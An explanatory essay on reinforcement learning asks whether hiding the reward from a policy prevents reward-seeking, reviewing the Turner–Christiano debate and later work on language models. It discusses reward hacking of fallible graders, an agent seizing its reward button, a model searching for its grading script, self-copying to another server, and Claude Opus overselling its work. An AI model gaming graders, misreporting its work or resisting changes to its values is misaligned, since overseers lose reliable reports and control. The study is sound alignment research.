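# Keeping the reward signal out of a learned policy's inputs

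## How reward reaches a policy, and what it means to keep it out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a learning procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots and coding assistants.

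In most of these systems, the reward goes to the learning procedure and never to the program being trained. Some AI safety researchers find this encouraging. They argue that a system that cannot observe its reward will not form goals about reward. Others answer that language models have read about rewards, graders and training before any reinforcement learning begins, so they know about reward even if they never observe their own. Both arguments depend on which parts of a training system the reward passes through, and this is easy to get wrong.

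### The training loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard textbook account in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent and an environment interact in steps. The environment presents a situation, the agent picks an action, and one step later the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. Many tasks break into episodes, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze, after which everything resets.

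Sutton and Barto's "agent", which receives the reward at every step, includes both the learner and the decision maker. In software these are usually two separate pieces. The decision maker is the policy, a function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and it is now almost always a neural network. The learner is an algorithm that changes the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and it is the only one of the two that has to receive the reward.

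OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of teaching code, shows the separation in a few lines. To choose an action, the code gives the network only the current observation. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. The observation goes into the network at the next step, while the reward goes onto a separate list. The code adds up that list only after the episode ends, then uses the total as a weight in the calculation that updates the network.

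That calculation is the policy gradient update. In its simplest form it reads

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ for the probability that the policy assigns to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, $R$ for the total reward of the episode, and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more probable. The learner multiplies this gradient by the reward for each action the policy chose. A large positive reward therefore produces a large change in that direction, a reward of zero produces no change, and a negative reward produces a change in the opposite direction. $R$ affects the policy only through this change to the weights, because the policy's only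 input when it acts is $o_t$.

For example, suppose a policy must press one of two buttons, left or right, and its observation never changes. Pressing left earns 3 and pressing right earns 1. The policy has one weight per button, both starting at 0, and converts them into probabilities with softmax (raise *e* to the power of each weight, then divide by the sum), which gives 50 percent each. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, and suppose the first two episodes contain one press of each button.

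For the left press, the gradient is +0.5 on the left weight and −0.5 on the right one. Multiplied by the step size and the reward of 3, these become changes of +0.15 and −0.15. For the right press, the signs flip, and the reward of 1 gives changes of −0.05 and +0.05. Together, the two presses bring the left weight to 0.10 and the right weight to −0.10, which raises the probability of pressing left from 50 to about 55 percent. If training continues in pairs of episodes and each update equals its average, that probability passes 90 percent on the seventeenth round. The policy never receives the 3 or the 1 as input, and its observation stays the same throughout training.

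The rewards still affect the policy by changing its weights, but the weights retain little information about them. If both rewards were multiplied by ten and the step size were divided by ten, every weight would come out exactly the same, so nobody could recover the two rewards by inspecting the finished policy.

### Three conditions for an unobserved reward

A training set-up keeps its reward unobserved when it meets three conditions:

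1. The training process computes the reward outside the episode, meaning outside the exchange of observations and actions in which the policy takes part.
2. The reward does not appear among the policy's observations. For a language model, that means it does not appear in the context window, the text the model has available as it writes.
3. No memory or text carries the reward into a later episode.

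The two-button policy meets all of them, and the ordinary training of language models largely does too. In that training, an episode is usually one response to one prompt, each action is one token (a word or a piece of a word), and grading starts after the response is complete.

Training on human feedback has worked this way from early on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used people's comparisons of paired summaries to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which summary a person would prefer. The reward model scored only whole summaries, and the episode ended when the policy produced its end-of-text token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which the reward is a single number at the final token and zero at every earlier step.

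The same goes for tasks with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with a reward that summed two rule-based scores, one for whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct and one for whether the response followed the required format. *RAPID* (2025) treats the entire response as one action, so an episode has a single step and no later step at which a reward could appear. In newer work such as *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (November 2026), the reward still arrives only after the response has ended.

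The conditions apply only to the reward's numerical value, so a policy may still observe the events that determine it. A maze-running policy observes that it has reached the exit, and a chess program observes the checkmate on the board. A policy can therefore have excellent evidence of how well it is doing without observing its reward. The conditions also allow a prompt to mention the reward without giving its value. *RAGEN* (2025) includes a bandit game, in which the player chooses between arms that give rewards at different rates, and the language model's prompt includes the instruction "Maximize your total reward by choosing which arm to pull".

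### How the reward gets back in

Some designers put the reward into the policy's inputs on purpose. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a network its last action and the reward that followed. The network was recurrent, meaning that its internal state persists from step to step. More recent systems often use transformers, the type of network behind language models, instead. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes how designers convert the entire sequence of actions, observations and rewards into tokens and feed them to the network.

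Reward can also leak into a policy's inputs by accident. Many Atari games display a running score, so a policy that observes the screen also observes the score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, noticed this while studying saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They had trained an agent on Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, and were surprised to find that the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. In some runs they then reset the displayed score to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers, and in others they froze it or made it count down from 3,000. Every change altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the damage was worse when the numbers appeared out of order.

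Amidar is deterministic, so a given score tends to coincide with a given stage of the game, and Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The experiment therefore does not support the conclusion that the agent cared about points. It does establish that a policy will use a reward signal left in its observations, for whatever purpose, even if nobody intended it to.

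A reward that arrives at the end of an episode comes too late for the policy to act on, so end-of-episode scoring hides it well. Joining several episodes into one undoes this, because the score from the first attempt can then be an input during the second. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, is built around such joins. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) explains that the environment resets between attempts while the agent's internal memory stays, and that the agent adapts without any change to its weights. *METTA* (2026) adds a dedicated memory that gathers information across the attempts. If rewards go into the memory, the policy is exposed to them and the third condition fails, even though each attempt may seem to hide the reward when viewed alone.

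A language model can receive reward as plain English in its context window, simply because the conversation continues. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) includes a bandit game in which the model chooses an arm, reads a message such as "You have received reward 1", and chooses again, for twenty turns in all.

Tests that the model can run itself are a subtler case. A common reward for programming tasks is whether the code passes a set of unit tests, small programs that check another program's output. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, lists this among the standard rule-based rewards. If a coding agent can run those same tests before it submits, the results reveal its reward while it can still change its answer. If the grader uses a different, hidden set, the visible tests are only evidence about the reward, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely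 the two sets agree. Most real coding environments fall somewhere between full agreement and none.

### Networks that predict the reward

The remaining route runs through the learner. It has caused more confusion than the others, because it leaves the policy's inputs untouched.

The two-button example had a lucky start. If both episodes had contained a press of the right button, the update would have pushed the policy towards the worse choice, since a reward of 1 is still positive. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect. With a baseline of 2, a left press counts as +1 and a right press as −1, so any pair of first presses, even two rights, raises the left weight by the same 0.10. Many algorithms get their baseline from a value network, or critic, which predicts future reward from an observation. The learner trains this network directly on the rewards.

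The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes training in three steps: the model acts over a number of episodes, a reward function rates its actions, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make good actions more likely. It concludes that the model never "sees" the reward. Readers replied that this describes only the simplest algorithms. Popular methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) add a critic, which learns from rewards. The essay's author agreed, but argued that this changes nothing for the policy network, because the critic matters only when the learner computes the update. Another reader pointed out that the policy and critic often share weights. The critic's gradients, which come from the reward, flow into those shared weights, so the policy effectively gets all the information about reward that it needs.

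In a shared design, the same layers serve a policy head and a value head by turning an observation $o$ into a list of features $h(o)$. The policy head computes action probabilities from $h$, and the value head uses the same features to forecast reward, $V = w \cdot h + b$. Training reduces the squared error $(V - R)^2$ by adjusting $w$, $b$, and the shared layers, which change by an amount proportional to $(V - R)\,w$. Every reward therefore affects the layers that the policy head reads from. Over many episodes, $h$ comes to contain whatever helps to forecast reward, and the policy head can use it.

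"All the information it needs" is too strong, because the policy gains access only to a forecast computed from the current observation, not to a record of past rewards. The forecast also applies to a situation as a whole and does not directly rank the actions available there. In the two-button task, the critic's forecast would settle near 2 while the policy still chose evenly and rise towards 3 as the policy improved, but it would never distinguish the left button from the right. The forecast is more useful in longer tasks, where a good move leads to a position with a higher forecast. The reward still counts as unobserved under the three conditions, but with a shared critic we can no longer make the stronger claim that nothing inside the policy represents reward.

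Engineers can close this route. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) studied the choice between shared and separate networks to improve performance, not safety. Its method trains the policy and the critic as separate networks for a while, then runs an auxiliary phase to copy useful features from the critic into the policy, with a penalty that keeps the policy's behaviour close to what it was. A single-network version detaches the critic's gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase, so the value head still learns but cannot alter anything the policy uses. This version performed almost as well as the one with two networks.

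Both versions still pass the critic's features to the policy in the auxiliary phase. Cobbe and colleagues found that some form of feature sharing was critical on Procgen, their set of procedurally generated video games, but they note that it is often unnecessary in environments with simpler inputs. Permanently blocking the gradient to keep reward-predicting features out is therefore likely to hurt performance on tasks where the policy has to learn visual features.

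Language-model training setups differ in whether the critic shares parameters with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in PPO-style training on human feedback the critic is often a value head attached to the policy model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes a shared body as common. In the 2020 summarisation work, the critic had completely separate parameters, because updates to shared parameters could have damaged the pretrained policy early in training. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, also uses a separate critic, a second full-size copy of the model with a value head in place of its language head.

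Most current training avoids the issue by having no critic. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the field has converged on a baseline computed from several responses to the same prompt. The learner averages the responses' rewards and compares each reward with the average, so no network has to predict reward.

A separate critic can even receive rewards as text in its context without exposing them to the policy. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* trains value functions whose context includes other attempts at the same prompt, each annotated with its reward.

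A policy that never receives reward as an input may still carry a forecast of it in its internal activity. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a forecast in a language model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads and writes, together with some measures of its uncertainty about each token. A linear regression was fitted on these to predict the average reward of the model's other responses to the same prompt, which left the model itself unchanged. Across four models and tasks in maths, coding, tool use and instruction following, this small probe was competitive with a separate critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate.

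So a forecast of reward can be read from the policy's activity even when no value head has trained the policy to encode it. This is probably because, where the reward is a mark for a correct answer, predicting it amounts to judging how hard the question is and whether the model can answer it. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that found both kinds of information in hidden states. Being able to extract a quantity by regression also does not show that the policy uses it when choosing what to write. Still, separating the networks is not enough to remove information about expected score from the policy's activity.

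### What hiding the reward costs

The main loss from keeping reward out of a policy's inputs is the ability to adapt within an episode. Wang and colleagues measured this in their simplest task, a bandit with two arms. Each arm's probability of reward was drawn at random at the start of every episode and stayed fixed for 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the network's weights and tested it on new pairs of arms. With the previous reward among its inputs, the network lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on all of their bandit tasks.

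The better arm changes from one episode to the next, so no setting of the weights can encode which arm it is. The policy has to infer it from the payouts, which are the only evidence. In the two-button task, left was always the better button, so the policy could learn that through slow changes to its weights.

How much a system loses without access to the reward therefore depends on whether it needs information during the task that only the reward can provide. A language model that answers one maths question and stops loses nothing, because it has no steps left to improve by the time its answer is scored. An agent that works for hours on a piece of software needs some sign of whether its approach is working, and without the reward it has to rely on compiler errors, program output and whatever tests it can run. The more closely these track the grader's score, the better the agent can correct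 itself, but the less of the reward remains hidden.

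## The argument that an agent will not pursue a reward it cannot observe

Designers who accept that loss for the sake of safety are relying on the claim that a policy which never observes its reward is unlikely to end up pursuing it. Researchers have defended stronger and weaker versions of this claim. The strongest, from 2019, holds that such a policy cannot pursue its reward at all.

### The maze with red doors

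Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) began as a summer-school talk about mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a training process produces a system with goals of its own. Mikulik had worked on a long report on the subject with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse. The essay first distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. A bottle cap can be highly optimised for its purpose, yet it pursues nothing. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans have goals that tend to go along with it, such as starting a family. But few people pursue replication itself, and Mikulik notes that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if they did.

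The essay then describes an imaginary agent that learns to solve mazes. It earns reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red. After training, the designers freeze the policy and put it in new mazes, where the exits are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. The agent might still find the exits. It might fail to act coherently, twitching or walking into walls. Or it might competently find the red object in every maze and ignore the door. This agent would seem to have the goal of reaching red things, even though it earned reward only for reaching doors.

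Mikulik notes that only the learner uses the reward, while the policy chooses actions without it. The essay concludes that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". At best, the policy's objective will be an accurate representation of the reward.

The maze example shows that several goals can fit the same training record. That would still be true if a panel in the corner of the maze displayed the reward, since the panel would only add one more candidate goal, "make the number go up". The case for hiding the reward as a safety measure depends on a separate argument, that an agent will not pursue a reward it cannot observe.

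A reader of the essay soon asked what would happen if the agent could observe its reward. The reader imagined a small light in the corner of a person's visual field that comes on whenever the person does something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so it was hard for evolution to make them care about it directly. With the light, they might have developed motivations aimed at the light, and later found out it was the output of some physical calculation. By analogy, an agent that observes its reward would be more likely to form goals about the reward and to tamper with the machinery that computes it. The reader also thought the extra information should improve the agent's judgement about which approaches are promising.

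Hubinger had been thinking along the same lines and published a proposed experiment in which agents observe their previous reward during training and researchers alter it afterwards. A commenter on the proposal noted that "RL agent" can mean either an agent that reinforcement learning has trained or an agent that takes reward as an input and plans to maximise it, like AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfect reasoner. The commenter suggested calling these an "RL-trained agent" and a "reward-maximizer", and illustrated the terms with the claim that an RL-trained agent without direct access to its rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer. This claim is much more modest than Mikulik's, because it only compares two training set-ups and doesn't rule anything out.

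### Turner's argument from what training reinforces

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, published a longer argument in July 2022. Mikulik had distinguished an agent's goal from its reward, and Turner went further by denying that reward expresses a goal at all. In Turner's view, reward is a reinforcement schedule that determines which of the policy's habits grow stronger.

Turner was arguing against the prediction that very capable trained agents will be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without task completion to task completion without reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns only an agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

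Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts a piece of trash in the bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations by strengthening the computations that produced them. These computations had to be about trash, because the correct arm movement depends on where the trash is. For example, one might detect a wrapper in the middle of the camera image, and another might move the arm towards it. No arm movement depended on the contents of the memory register that holds the reward, so there is no comparable reason for training to produce a computation that tracks the register.

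The policy gradient formula supports this argument for any single update. The observation, the action and the current weights determine the direction of the weight change, and the reward only scales or reverses it.

Later, the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes updates. By then its decisions come from computations about trash. If it considers pressing the button itself, it can predict that this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash. That is a bad outcome by its current standards, so it leaves the button alone. Turner suggested that people usually avoid hijacking their own reward systems for the same reason, because they have come to care about other things that would suffer. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the argument, remarked that the robot might still take control of the button to prevent unwanted changes to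 its values. Pope called this power-seeking, not reward-seeking, though it would still worry the robot's owner.

Turner allowed for exceptions. An agent that happened to press the button while exploring early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect. He also expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value.

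Why would the young robot not think "putting trash away will lead to reward", and have that thought reinforced along with the action? Turner replied by asking why it would not think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". This is a fair answer for a network that starts from random weights, because it has no more concept of reward than of blue walls, and hiding the reward removes the most direct way for it to learn that concept. If the camera image included a running count of button presses, computations that use the count could be active while the robot worked, and the updates could strengthen them.

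The rest of the argument depends on which goal formed first, not on whether the reward is hidden. A robot that already cares about trash has the same reason to leave the button alone whether or not it can observe a counter.

### Cannot, probably will not, or less likely than otherwise

The discussion so far includes three different claims: that a policy cannot pursue a reward it never observes, that it probably will not, and that it is less likely to do so than if it observed the reward.

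In the remark about direct access, Mikulik claims that an agent cannot pursue a reward it cannot observe, and *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* repeats the claim. That essay compares reinforcement learning to breeding the dogs that sit on command and killing the rest, without ever giving a dog a biscuit. It then treats it as obvious that the model will learn a goal other than getting more reward, because the model does not see the reward.

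An agent could pursue a reward it cannot observe. People pursue things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after their death. They form an idea of the thing from what they can observe, then judge their actions by the likely effect on it. A policy could do the same with reward, by working out what its grader scores highly and acting accordingly. Keeping the reward out of its inputs removes one source of evidence about the grader, but the wording of the task or a visible set of tests may provide others. Mikulik's own essay allows that a policy's objective might represent the reward accurately, and a policy with that objective would behave much like one that pursued the reward itself.

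The comparative claim is much harder to reject. Another reader of Mikulik's essay separated the objective of the training process from any signal of pleasure inside the agent. Animals have both, but they experience only pleasure, which roughly stands in for the genetic fitness that is hidden from them. The reader noted that rats will stimulate their own pleasure circuits but do not delude themselves that they have left many descendants. A rat has no concept of descendants, so the comparison doesn't test visibility alone. It does illustrate why visibility matters, because an animal can learn to pursue a signal it experiences without understanding what the signal is for, but it needs a concept of a hidden quantity to pursue it.

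The effect of a display will vary with the task. A display makes no difference when the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on such a reward, which surprised one participant in the 2019 discussion. A display also lets the agent pursue the displayed number instead of the reward, and the two goals differ once the agent can alter the display. The Amidar agent relied on the score on its screen but gave no sign that raising it was a goal. A display adds less if a policy already has the concept of reward from elsewhere.

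In a later debate, one researcher used an analogy with evolution to argue that reward is a hard goal to learn. Policies observe video and text that do not include the reward, just as our ancestors never observed genes, so evolution could more easily make them care about children than about genes. The reply was that a capable policy may well understand the idea of reward while it is still being trained, whereas no early human understood genes.

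The same debate raised the question of what "reward" would refer to after training, when nobody is computing one. An agent might care about the specific computers used in its training, about impressing its critic, or about getting the highest possible fraction of the available reward, and each goal would lead to different behaviour. Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a workable answer for ordinary use. Developers often train on random samples of a deployed model's work, so the model can aim for the reward the current episode would receive if it were sampled. The answer is less clear for an agent that has copied itself to another server and whose original laboratory no longer exists.

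### Whether training selects for reasoning about reward

In a reply to Turner, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, disputed the claim that a policy probably will not pursue a hidden reward. He argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher if it chooses the actions it expects to lead to reward than if it simply tries to complete the task. Training moves policies towards higher scores, so over time it should tend to produce policies that reason about reward.

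A policy can gain by pursuing the reward instead of the task only where the two differ, and with real graders they do. Suppose human graders judge summaries correctly 98 times in 100, and in the other two cases prefer a fluent summary with a mistake in it. A policy that always writes the accurate summary earns the reward 98 times, while one that writes whatever it predicts the graders will prefer can earn it all 100 times. Neither policy observes the reward, so hiding it does not remove the second policy's advantage.

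Turner's first answer was that this style of argument proves too much. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care mainly about genetic fitness, so "We selected for X, so we get something that optimises X" is not a valid inference. Christiano found the analogy weak because humans do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which he said further selection would strengthen. He also doubted that human minds are simply the product of reinforcement learning on an internal reward, so he did not think we could infer much about trained agents from people's indifference to their reward circuitry. Turner is right that the inference is invalid, since a single counterexample defeats a general rule. But Christiano needed only a tendency for selection on X to produce something that optimises X, and evolution is imperfect evidence about that because for most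 of its history it acted on animals with no concept of fitness.

Turner also argued that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things to the same degree. Something other than reward must determine which kind training produces. Christiano accepted this for a reward that matches the task perfectly, but called that an extremely strong condition. For example, a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

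A policy does a task, the graders come to believe that it did, the training system records a high reward, and the learner strengthens the behaviour. A policy could care about any link in this chain, and when two neighbouring links don't match during training, a policy that cares about the later one scores higher. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which generalises reward-seeking to related motivations, leaves out AIs whose motivations lie earlier in the causal chain. Its stated suspicion is that these AIs are less dangerous, because they are less ambitious and their coherence depends more on being in their usual circumstances.

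Training may not find a policy even if it would earn a higher score. Gradient descent makes small changes to existing weights, so it can miss a better policy if models with similar weights earn little reward. A reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* raised this objection to the essay's claim that reinforcement learning will obviously select for a model with an internal goal closely tied to the grader's approval. Regularisation, which penalises a network for departing from simpler or earlier behaviour, can also favour a policy that scores slightly lower.

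Christiano did not think such obstacles were enough to establish the argument. GPT-3, an early large language model, must have started out with crude statistical associations between words, and gradient descent still led it to represent their meanings. If training can create those representations from nothing, it is unclear why it could not also create reasoning about reward. Turner answered that language-model pretraining supplies an exact gradient towards the desired output, while reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the agent happens to try. His essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he revised it to describe reward as carving habits into the network, which allows for new computations as well as stronger old ones. The revision weakens the inference that training will not make the robot think about reward because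 it was not already doing so.

Turner's case relied heavily on which actions the agent happens to try. Textbook convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the best policy for a reward function, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. Turner gave the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth a reward of 1 each, and then enters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never goes to the blueberry, it never receives the update that would make it prefer blueberries.

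The two-button policy from earlier makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Let one weight stand for the raspberry and one for the blueberry, and let $p$ be the probability of choosing the blueberry. The average change per episode in the gap between the two weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\theta_{\text{blue}} - \theta_{\text{rasp}})\right] = 2\alpha\, p(1-p)(100 - 1)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy that chooses each berry half the time moves towards the blueberry by an average of about 5 per episode. A policy that chooses the blueberry once in a million episodes moves towards it by an average of about 0.00002. All of that movement comes from the rare blueberry episodes, because each raspberry pushes the policy very slightly the other way. If $p$ is exactly zero, the policy never changes, however large the blueberry's reward is.

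Turner added that a reflective agent could deliberately hold $p$ at zero because it would foresee that blueberries would change what it wants. Another participant found this bizarre, since an agent that can predict how a future reward will alter its weights can presumably predict the reward too, and should then pursue it. The participant was confident that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. A defender of Turner's view replied that an agent can predict a reward without pursuing it. A planning agent chooses between predicted futures with a learned value function, which may rank raspberries higher, much as people decline cocaine even when they expect it to be intensely pleasurable.

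The two sides came closer to agreement when one critic proposed a test. An agent does a simple task near its starting point, and a pattern of buttons elsewhere on the grid determines its reward. In 99 percent of episodes an automatic system sets the pattern to match success at the task, and in the rest it sets the pattern at random. The critic expected an ordinary policy-gradient agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone, provided that careless presses usually gave very bad rewards. He expected a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to manipulate the buttons, and an agent designed for thorough exploration to be better still at finding the extra 1 percent. Turner said these predictions roughly matched his own, though he still doubted that an exploring agent would end up pursuing reward if the button was out of easy reach early in training.

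Much of the disagreement arises because people have different agents and different kinds of reward-seeking in mind. An agent with limited exploration may never try to seize a distant button, which is a good reason to doubt that it will learn to do so. The same argument is weak for a policy learning to please a fallible grader. As Christiano pointed out, ordinary attempts at a task vary in how much the grader likes them, so training will encounter the difference without unusual exploration. A policy that slants its summaries towards the graders' tastes need not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since it might still choose a good summary over an unearned reward.

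In a 2023 note, Turner limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. He had also said in the 2022 essay that he had not tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. He later acknowledged that thoughts about reward may be present from the beginning in that case.

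## The objection that language models already know what reward is

Turner's trash-collecting robot began with random weights, so it was no more likely to represent reward than blue walls. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a very large body of text, which includes reinforcement learning textbooks, papers on reward models, marking schemes for school exams, and online arguments about AI systems that cheat on their tests. The model can therefore write a competent page on how its developers will probably grade it before anyone has computed a reward for it.

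In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments for this reason. He had reasoned that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training for reward to become its main goal, but that it would not know about reward that early. People seemed to follow the same order, since they value friends and hobbies long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner wrote that in 2022 he had not understood that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins. He had been most comfortable thinking about robots whose trainers press a button.

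### How training strengthens thoughts about a hidden number

Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, already describes a way that an agent could learn to seek reward. In his example, a person is eating pizza with friends. If the person takes the first bite while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be, the reward strengthens that thought, and the person becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to expect it in an agent early in training. Pretraining provides a reason, because a language model learns the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

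The process is unusually direct in models that write a chain of thought before they answer, because every token of that text is an action in the policy gradient formula. Suppose a model has to summarise a report, and its chain of thought says that the grader will probably check for the main figures. It includes the figures and the summary scores well. The learner then raises the probability of every token in the response, including the remark about the grader. The model never receives the score as an input, but next time it is slightly more likely to start its chain of thought with a remark about the grader.

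Training also makes the model's accurate guesses about its grader more common. If the model sometimes guesses that the grader prefers brevity and sometimes that it prefers detail, and detailed answers score higher, the model will guess detail more often. After enough episodes, it acts on an accurate assumption about its grader without having observed a score.

How quickly this happens depends on how often the model thinks about the grader to begin with. Take the fallible graders from earlier, who reward an accurate summary 98 times in 100. Suppose a model can either just write the accurate summary or first work out what the graders will prefer, which earns the reward every time. Let $p$ be the probability that it does the second. By the formula used for the two berries, the gap between the two weights grows by an average of

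$$2\alpha\, p(1-p)(1.00 - 0.98)$$

per episode. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p$ starting at 1 percent, and ignoring chance, the two approaches become equally common after about 27,000 episodes. If $p$ starts at one in a million, it takes about 250 million. A real network has far more than two weights, so the absolute numbers mean little, but a behaviour that starts out rare will still take much longer to grow. Pretraining raises the starting frequency. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the policy observes its reward.

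### The experimental subject who guesses the hypothesis

*Demand characteristics*, an essay from March 2026, compares this process to a familiar problem in psychology experiments. Participants often work out what the researchers hope to find, and some then behave accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose demand characteristics. In the essay's main example, a student takes a summer job as a guard in the 1971 Stanford prison experiment. He has read earlier work by Philip Zimbardo, who ran the study, and suspects that the researchers want to show how prisons make guards cruel, so he acts cruelly. The story is partly invented, but it draws on footage of the experiment and an interview with a real guard.

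A language model has likewise already learned from its training text how developers train models on human feedback and what alignment evaluations usually look like, so it can recognise an evaluation without being told. The account requires only that the model know this, not that it want reward. The essay assumes that models start out indifferent to reward, and compares them to people, who it says would not do something merely because they had heard that it strongly stimulates the brain's reward circuits. The comparison is weak, because people do try drugs for roughly that reason. The point about models is still sound, because predicting text about reward requires knowing about reward but not wanting it.

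This account fills a gap in Turner's. If reinforcement learning does not by itself make an agent think about reward, such thoughts must come from somewhere else, most obviously the text the model has read. Reinforcement learning then amplifies them wherever the grader's scores diverge from the intended behaviour, for example because the grader scores confident answers above correct ones, cannot distinguish real competence from apparent competence, or applies conflicting criteria.

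The prison comparison does not fit a hidden reward in one respect, because the student observes his reward. He can hear the researchers behind the wall. When he raises his voice at a prisoner, they exclaim and ask for a close-up, and when they stay quiet, he revises his theory. A closer match to end-of-episode training would be a guard who hears nothing and forgets each day by the next morning, while someone adjusts his habits overnight according to how pleased the researchers were. He would still become crueller if he sometimes tried cruelty, and his guesses about the study would still improve. But he could not test a theory against the researchers' reactions and revise it during the day.

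*Demand characteristics* applies its account to an experimental OpenAI model that wrote about evaluations more and more during capabilities training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had studied the model in their work on scheming, in which a model strategically pursues hidden aims of its own. The essay proposes that the model had no such aim. In the transcripts it cites, the model reasons about the score but never mentions anything the score might be for.

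The two explanations lead to different predictions. If researchers remove every sign of an evaluation, or credibly tell the model that nobody is evaluating it, the guessing should fade, whereas a schemer would keep pursuing its aim. The guessing should also increase more with a model's knowledge and reasoning ability than with its tendency to pursue goals. The existing data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the experimental model was always in settings that resembled evaluations, and it searched for the grading script, which a schemer might also do. A sceptic could add that the model was following instructions in a sophisticated way or trying to please. To rule that out, researchers would need to give the model a rigid, impersonal marking scheme that conflicts with the task and see which it follows.

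*Demand characteristics* doubts that making the reward harder to work out would help, because a capable model "will model any signal given enough interaction". That doesn't follow for a reward that never enters the context, since the model cannot learn from interacting with a score it never receives. It can only guess, and the learner can select only among the guesses it makes. Suppose a faulty grader gives higher marks to answers with an even number of words. A model that could observe its scores might eventually notice this, while one that couldn't would be unlikely to think of it. Training might still give the second model a habit of writing answers with an even number of words.

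### Habits and pursuit

Such a habit involves no thought about reward, and the same may be true of some behaviour that looks like reward-seeking. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a summer 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a behaviour that was rewarded during training and now persists whether or not it serves any purpose. Flexible pursuit changes when the way to get reward changes. One of the essay's examples is that Anthropic's Claude Opus models tend to oversell their work. Users can easily get Opus to agree that overselling is unwelcome, but find it nearly impossible to make the model stop. A model that was trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, should have been able to adjust.

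One researcher who studies how models reason about graders objected that the evidence increasingly shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced of this, so they disagreed mainly about how much of everyday misbehaviour it explains. The way to tell the two positions apart is to change a model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with invented documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), and found that behaviour followed those beliefs more strongly later in reinforcement learning.

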